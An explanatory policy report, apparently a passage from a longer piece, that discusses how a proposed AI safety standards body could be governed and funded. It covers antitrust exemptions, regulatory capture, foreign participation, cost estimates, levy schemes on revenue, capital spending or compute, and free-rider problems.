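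The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. An exemption could protect rivals that agree on a common safety test, but a badly drafted one could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or delay a competitor. Hassabis wants the standards body he proposes to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the risks become serious enough. That might be good for safety, but competition authorities normally try to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell.

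Supporters reply that without some protection, each company will cut its safety work for fear of losing business to the others. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate thousands of competing brokers because Congress put the arrangement into law. His proposed exemption would cover safety coordination under a public supervisor, which could reject rules that harm competition.

A 2004 law already gives ordinary standards bodies limited protection in antitrust cases. It generally spares them triple damages if they notify the government of their work and their procedures are open and balance different interests. A body run by three competitors might not qualify. The law does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body.

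In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The companies paid the recruits' membership fees and travel costs, and won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the leading conduit maker immunity from antitrust liability. The association's rules had not stopped the companies from buying a majority, so an AI body that sells memberships should prevent one company from paying for many voters.

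### Whether an industry-funded body would be strict

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers that fund it over small investors, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

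Brokers must pay FINRA by law, so this leniency probably comes less from fear of losing their fees than from the industry's seats on the board and from staff who may later want jobs at the firms they inspect. An AI body could have the same faults even if its levy were perfectly secure.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that developers should advise on the rules but not write them alone, and that a public authority must set the final standards. It cites companies that weakened their own safety commitments over the past year. The planned Standards Authority would not meet these requirements, but a body whose supervisor approves every rule might.

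Thomas replies that companies can capture any regulator, and that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying. He proposes that independent board members outnumber industry members by two or three, and that candidates need majority support from both groups. Only the board could remove its members, which would protect them from both the president and the companies. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that such rules are enough, because independent members may develop new conflicts of interest over time. They would not let companies fund the writing of standards at all.

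### Why Chinese developers would take part

A Chinese developer would gain little from a voluntary American body. The developer would have to show an unreleased model to an organisation that works with US security agencies, and perhaps pay to do so. Under Hassabis's proposal, access to the American market would eventually depend on passing the tests, wherever a model was developed. That could persuade a company that sells to American businesses to take part but, as Kahn observes, it would not affect a model built for the Chinese army.

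Thomas would bind foreign companies without giving them votes or board seats. He argues that their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the organisation had certified it. A Chinese developer would contribute indirectly, through the levy on computing power, if its model ran on American computers, but it would pay nothing if the model ran on servers in China.

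Models with downloadable weights are harder to charge for, because the developer may earn nothing from an American company that runs its model. Thomas would put the burden on the companies that deploy such models. The supervisor could test the models at public expense and list those that passed. American taxpayers would then pay to test some Chinese models, which is a reasonable use of public money because the public would bear the risk and the developer has no reason to pay.

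None of this would make the body global. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies such as Japan and South Korea to hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National. Governments in such a coalition could pay jurisdictional contributions and ask for seats in return. That would make the body less American, but it would also have more funders to satisfy.

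Google has suggested that each country eventually test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. China would then pay to test Chinese models and the United States to test American ones, so neither would have to send most of its testing budget abroad. They would still need to share the cost of developing common test methods and checking each other's results. Those checks would be the hardest part to agree on, because a country that approved its own models too easily would put other countries at risk.

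## A worked budget for a global AI safety standards body

A global AI safety body that only wrote standards might cost about $25 million a year, and one that also tested models might cost about $200 million. The leading AI companies could easily afford either. The harder problem is dividing the bill so that no important payer refuses, and the body can keep operating if one does.

### The cost of each version

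*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what one for AI would cost. The budgets ranged from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to $3 billion a year for the International Space Station. The paper estimates that enforcing standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year, and building scientific consensus $5 million to $50 million a year.

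The top of the enforcement range is ten times the bottom, and some of the assumptions behind it have changed. Curl assumed an organisation of governments, while most of the 2026 proposals are for private bodies. He counted about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. Probably few of them can still afford to compete at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that development costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

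Compulsory audits were hypothetical when Curl wrote, but in July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring large frontier developers to be audited every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

The payers' revenues have also grown greatly. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, up 1,089% from the year before, which implies about $390 million in 2024. A $200 million budget would have been about half of Anthropic's 2024 revenue, but it is only 0.3% of a year's revenue at the rate the company reached in the third quarter of 2026.

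The estimates below are built up from staff and tests instead of from other organisations' budgets.

| Annual cost | Standards only | Standards and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 staff at $450,000 each, including rent and meetings | $18m | $18m |
| Support for 60 experts who could not otherwise take part, at $50,000 each | $3m | $3m |
| Addition to reserves | $4m | $4m |
| 100 test engineers at $1m each | None | $100m |
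| Computing for 60 rounds of tests at $1m each | None | $60m |
| Secure premises and extra reserves | None | $15m |
| Total | $25m | $200m |

The cost per employee is close to what AVERI, the auditing institute, planned to spend per employee. The engineers' pay is based on the benchmark Thomas used for his proposed regulator. The figure of 60 rounds is based on an assumed 15 models, each with four new releases a year.

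The computing cost is the least certain figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that one widely used programming test, SWE-bench Verified, costs thousands of dollars to run on some models. The overall cost of such tests is rising, even though the price of any given level of performance is falling. A round of 100 tests, each run twice at $5,000 a run, would cost $1 million. Developers could reduce the bill by letting the body use their models for free, but the body would then depend on that free access.

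Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million, or about $87 million at Curl's exchange rate. If testing cost only that much, the total would fall to about $112 million. If developers released twice as many models and the body doubled its engineers and computing to keep up, the total would rise to $360 million. Both totals are within Curl's range for enforcement.

### Curl's five principles

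Curl proposed five principles for funding an international AI organisation:

1. Calculate compulsory contributions in a way that aligns the members' incentives with the organisation's.
2. Be flexible with members that cannot pay, but have penalties for those that will not.
3. Make sure the core work could continue if every voluntary contribution stopped.
4. Adopt formal rules for donations that donors reserve for particular projects.
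5. Earn some income from services.

The International Maritime Organization follows the first principle by charging countries according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. CERN, the European physics laboratory, followed the second when it suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis. For the fourth principle, Curl borrows three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on each donor's share, and a list of acceptable conditions.

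The third principle is the hardest for a private body to meet, because such a body cannot compel anyone to pay. Even some treaty organisations do not meet it. The International Organization for Migration, for example, relied on voluntary contributions for 95% of its 2024 budget.

### Levies on developers

A levy could be based on revenue, capital spending or training compute (the computing power a developer uses to train its models). The examples below are all fixed-total levies, like the GASB's.

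Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $50 billion at the end of November. Google, Meta and SpaceX have large businesses besides AI models, so the levy would need a rule for identifying their AI revenue. Suppose that the rule produced $50 billion for Google and $16 billion each for Meta and SpaceX. The five companies' combined base would then be $200 billion, and the rates would be

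$25m / $200bn = 0.0125% for standards only,

$200m / $200bn = 0.1% with testing.

With testing, Anthropic would pay $68 million, OpenAI and Google $50 million each, and Meta and SpaceX $16 million each.

Fixing the levy's rate instead of its total would work badly in such a fast-growing industry. At 0.1%, Anthropic would have owed $4.6 million on its 2025 revenue and would owe 15 times as much on its latest annualised revenue. The levy should also use audited revenue for a past year. OpenAI's annualised figure includes a projection of how much customers will use its products, and the company has an interest in making that projection high for investors and low for a levy.

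Capital spending is easier to find in company accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies pay 0.05% of their AI-related capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It estimates that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company.

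Capital spending has since risen sharply. The table applies their rate to the 2026 figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of these figures are the top of a range. The table counts all capital spending because the companies do not report spending on AI models separately.

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Bill at 0.05% | Share of a $25m budget | Share of a $200m budget |
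|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $110m | $6.6m | $53m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $205bn | $103m | $6.2m | $50m |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $85m | $5.1m | $41m |
| Meta | $145bn | $73m | $4.4m | $35m |
| SpaceX | $88bn | $44m | $2.7m | $21m |
| Total | $828bn | $414m | $25m | $200m |

The proposed rate would now raise twice what the testing body needs. A rate of 0.024% would be enough, or 0.003% for standards alone. The base also changes within a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that in January the four largest spenders planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion.

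More seriously, this levy charges the wrong companies. Amazon would pay the most, although some of its spending is on warehouses. Anthropic and OpenAI get much of their computing power from other companies, so they would pay little or nothing directly. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but much of that would appear in its suppliers' accounts. The suppliers could pass the levy on, but Anthropic would still not be billed directly, and so might not get a seat.

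Fees could be based on training compute, which is closer to what makes a model worth testing. Developers seldom publish their compute, so the figures here are hypothetical. If five developers used 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units, a $200 million budget would cost them $2 million per unit, and they would pay $80 million, $50 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million. With a $25 million budget, each would pay an eighth as much.

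This levy would need frequent adjustment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found that the total compute used to train AI models grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. At that pace, a fixed price per unit would multiply the body's income by 40 in two years, and more and more companies would cross a fixed threshold for paying. A developer could also reduce its bill by training more efficiently, without making its model safer. Large-scale evasion would be difficult, though, because a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses as much electricity as a small city.

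### Equal fees, country shares and audit fees

Equal membership fees need no measurement. Six members would each pay $4.2 million for standards only, or $33 million with testing. The $4.2 million fee is around ten times what members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to have paid in 2024. If all 45 of Curl's companies joined, the fees would fall to $560,000 and $4.4 million, but a small company would pay the same as Google. The International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, avoids this by charging clothing brands on a sliding scale.

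If countries paid instead, they could share the cost in proportion to gross domestic product (GDP) or AI activity. The GDP figures below are rounded estimates for 2025. No agreed measure of AI activity exists, so the last two columns use an invented split of the world's AI computing power.

| Payer | GDP | Share of $25m by GDP | Share of $200m by GDP | Computing power | Share of $200m by computing power |
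|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31tn | $8.9m | $71m | 70% | $140m |
| European Union | $21tn | $6.0m | $48m | 6% | $12m |
| China | $19tn | $5.5m | $44m | 15% | $30m |
| Japan, India and Britain together | $12tn | $3.4m | $28m | 6% | $12m |
| Canada and South Korea together | $4tn | $1.1m | $9m | 3% | $6m |

Charging by computing power fits Curl's first principle better, because countries with large AI industries create more of the work. But a country that paid 70% would expect to run the body. Curl would cap contributions and keep votes separate from payments. With a 22% cap, like the United Nations', the other countries would have to pay 2.6 times what the table shows.

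Curl gives auditing as an example of a service the body could sell. He estimated that auditing 45 companies at about $200,000 each would bring in $10 million, rounded up from $9 million. The $9 million is 36% of the standards-only budget and less than 5% of the budget with testing.

Little of that money would be left for writing standards, because the body would have to pay for the audits. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca that took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, and included no technical tests of individual models. At $200 an hour, that audit would cost $400,000, twice Curl's fee. To cover the whole $200 million from 60 rounds of tests, the body would have to charge $3.3 million a round, about 1% of the cost of a $300 million training programme.

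### What happens when the largest payer leaves

The table compares the schemes if the largest payer leaves and the budget stays the same. The test-fee figures are based on the assumption that one developer accounts for 12 of the 60 rounds.

| Scheme | Largest payer | Its share | Increase for everyone else if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees, six members | Any member | 17% | 20% |
| Test fees | A developer with 12 rounds | 20% | 25% |
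| Levy on capital spending | Amazon | 27% | 36% |
| Levy on revenue | Anthropic | 34% | 52% |
| Country shares by GDP | United States | 36% | 55% |
| Levy on training compute | The developer with 40 units | 40% | 67% |
| Country shares by computing power | United States | 70% | 233% |

If the body also dropped the departing developer's 12 rounds, it would save $12 million in computing, and test fees would rise by 18% instead of 25%.

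Charging in proportion to AI activity is fairer than charging equal fees, but it makes funding less stable because the body depends most on whoever is most active. Equal fees spread that dependence but ignore differences in size.

### Who would benefit without paying

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Cost hardly explains this, since Meta would owe $35 million under the capital spending levy, or 0.024% of its capital spending. Meta is more likely to object to delays and outside control. If it refused a voluntary levy, the other developers would have to pay 21% more, and the body would have no right to test Meta's models.

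Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have little revenue to charge. If they produce 6 of the 15 models the body tests but earn 5% of the revenue, testing their models would take 24 rounds and cost about $64 million in computing and engineers' time, while the revenue levy would collect $10 million from them. A levy on training compute would collect more from them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may avoid the problem by leaving them out. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in its first round of evaluations.

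Many Chinese labs publish open-weight models and sell mainly outside the United States, so an American levy could apply only to their American business. If China joined, it would pay a country share on their behalf, but China has shown little interest in similar efforts. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

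Countries often adopt a standard without paying for it, a familiar problem for the IFRS Foundation, and most support for AI oversight so far has not required any money. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September. If only the six signatories of the Paris call paid (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), France's share by GDP would be about $11 million for standards only and $86 million with testing. It is conceivable that France would pay $11 million, but not $86 million, at least while the other countries benefit for free.

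Firms that build products on the models can be charged indirectly, through the prices they pay developers. If developers passed on a 0.1% levy in full, a firm that spent $1 million a year on a model would pay another $1,000. Firms that run downloaded models on their own computers would avoid this charge. Kalkar and colleagues want companies that deploy AI to contribute directly as the market for evaluation grows.

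| Scheme | Developers that stay out | Countries that adopt without paying | Firms that build on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | Pay nothing | Pay nothing | Pay through members' prices |
| Levy on revenue or capital spending | Pay only if a law applies to them | Pay nothing, but the body does not rely on them | Pay through prices, unless they run open-weight models |
| Levy on training compute | Pay only if a law applies to them, even if they give models away | Pay nothing, but the body does not rely on them | Pay through prices, unless they run open-weight models |
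| Country shares | Their governments pay, if they join | Leave a gap in the budget | Pay as taxpayers |
| Test fees | Pay only if they need the certificate | Pay nothing, but the body does not rely on them | Pay through prices |

### What could make them pay without a treaty

Access to a large market is the strongest incentive. Anthropic earns about $186 million a day at its latest rate. If a new model raised that by 10%, delaying its release by 11 days would cost the company more than the testing body's annual budget. ARI (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers would pay for a certificate that let them avoid this uncertainty.

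Only a government can offer that bargain, and the American government already does some testing itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's centre has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic that let it evaluate models before release. A developer might reasonably refuse to pay a second examiner unless the centre accepted that examiner's results in place of its own.

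Governments can also require a certificate when they buy AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends including audits in public procurement, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer would pay $3.3 million for a round of tests if the contracts that depended on it brought in more profit than that. Such a requirement gives governments influence without new legislation, but it has no effect on labs that do not sell to them. It also funds the standards body only if governments require something the body sells.

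Insurance has long been used to encourage safety. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection companies. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will similarly give discounts to AI companies that undergo independent assessment. They acknowledge that a fault in a widely used model could cause losses around the world at once, whereas a boiler damages one building. Insurers may prefer to exclude such risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow those exclusions, and to require explicit cover for frontier companies that sell to governments.

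Recognition by regulators costs governments the least. Illinois requires its auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not specify who decides whether they meet these requirements. If Illinois accepted the body's accreditation as proof, auditors would have a reason to buy it. Connecticut has a pilot scheme in which approved organisations verify AI systems, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring assessments of very large developers every six months.

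Regulators can also order a review and make the company pay for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does this when it requires an independent "skilled person" to examine a financial firm. An AI regulator with the same power could name the standards body as the reviewer, which would bring in income from companies that had not joined.

### A mixed scheme and the objections to it

No single scheme gets money from all three groups and also survives the loss of its largest payer. A mixed scheme for the $200 million budget could work as follows:

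- Governments pay $25 million for writing standards, divided by GDP.
- Developers pay $1 million for each round of tests, which covers the computing and raises $60 million.
- A compulsory levy on developers' revenue, at 0.0575%, raises the remaining $115 million for engineers and secure premises.

If Anthropic had needed 12 rounds of tests and then left, the other four developers' bills would rise by 32%, from $124 million to $163 million. They would rise by 52% if the levy paid for everything. If the United States stopped paying its country share, the body would lose less than 5% of its budget.

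The case for this scheme starts from Nguyen and colleagues' principle that developers should not pay for the text of the standards. The strongest objection is that governments are unreliable and have their own favourites. Without a treaty, their shares are voluntary, so the scheme fails the most important part of Curl's third principle. The law could let the levy rise to 0.07% if governments stopped paying. This would keep the standards going, but they would then depend on the companies' money, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

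Developers should, however, pay for testing. They create the risks, profit from the models and know the models best. Kalkar and colleagues cite an economic argument that such companies may spend too little on understanding their own risks unless forced to spend more. The objection is that testing mainly benefits the public, which would normally justify using taxes. A developer that pays for its tests may also feel entitled to influence them. A separate fund that collects the money and assigns the testers would reduce that influence. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for retesting that neither the payers nor the original evaluators could veto.

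Splitting the developers' payment between test fees and a levy ties what they pay to the amount of testing, without making the engineers' salaries depend on each quarter's releases. But charging per test gives developers a reason to submit fewer versions. They might call a substantial change a minor update to save $1 million or, more plausibly, to save time. The body would need its own definition of a new release and the right to apply it.

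The levy has to be compulsory because it covers costs that continue when a developer leaves. All five companies in the revenue example are American, so a single act of Congress could secure most of the money. The most damaging objection to the scheme is that Congress would then control 58% of the body's income. The body would hardly be global, and Chinese or European developers would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. Other countries could pass matching levies as their developers grew, though that could take many years.

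Finally, the scheme assumes that voluntary contributions can fund its first years. One model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. Six AI companies could contribute $25 million each to fund a trial testing programme at $50 million a year for three years. But the Oversight Board still depends on Meta to top up its trust. A trial AI body would likewise have to ask its founders for more money in the third year, when its staff would be worried about their jobs, so governments would need to commit to the levy before the trial began.

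### Choices that depend on values

Better evidence could improve many of these figures. A year of real tests would show what a round costs and whether fees discourage developers from submitting models, but not who ought to pay. People who think those who create a risk should pay to control it will favour a levy on training compute, even for a developer that earns nothing from its models. People who care more about ability to pay will prefer a levy on revenue. For makers of open-weight models, the difference could be tens of millions of dollars a year.

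Countries must also decide whether to give a vote to those that pay nothing, since a model's failure could harm their people too. The largest contributors may say they will not fund a body they cannot control. Researchers can estimate how many of them would leave, but those estimates cannot determine how much safety is worth giving up for an equal vote.

An American body could have secure income within a year or two of a vote in Congress. A body with broad international support would take longer to secure it, and by then some of the models it should have tested would already be in use.

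The most expensive choice is which harms to test for. The $200 million budget covers testing the models themselves and the worst things they might do. Kalkar and colleagues object to concentrating on catastrophes, because people already suffer from more ordinary failures when employers, schools and public agencies use AI. Examining 20 uses of each of the 15 models would take 300 more evaluations. At $400,000 each, the cost of a review like AstraZeneca's, that would add $120 million a year.
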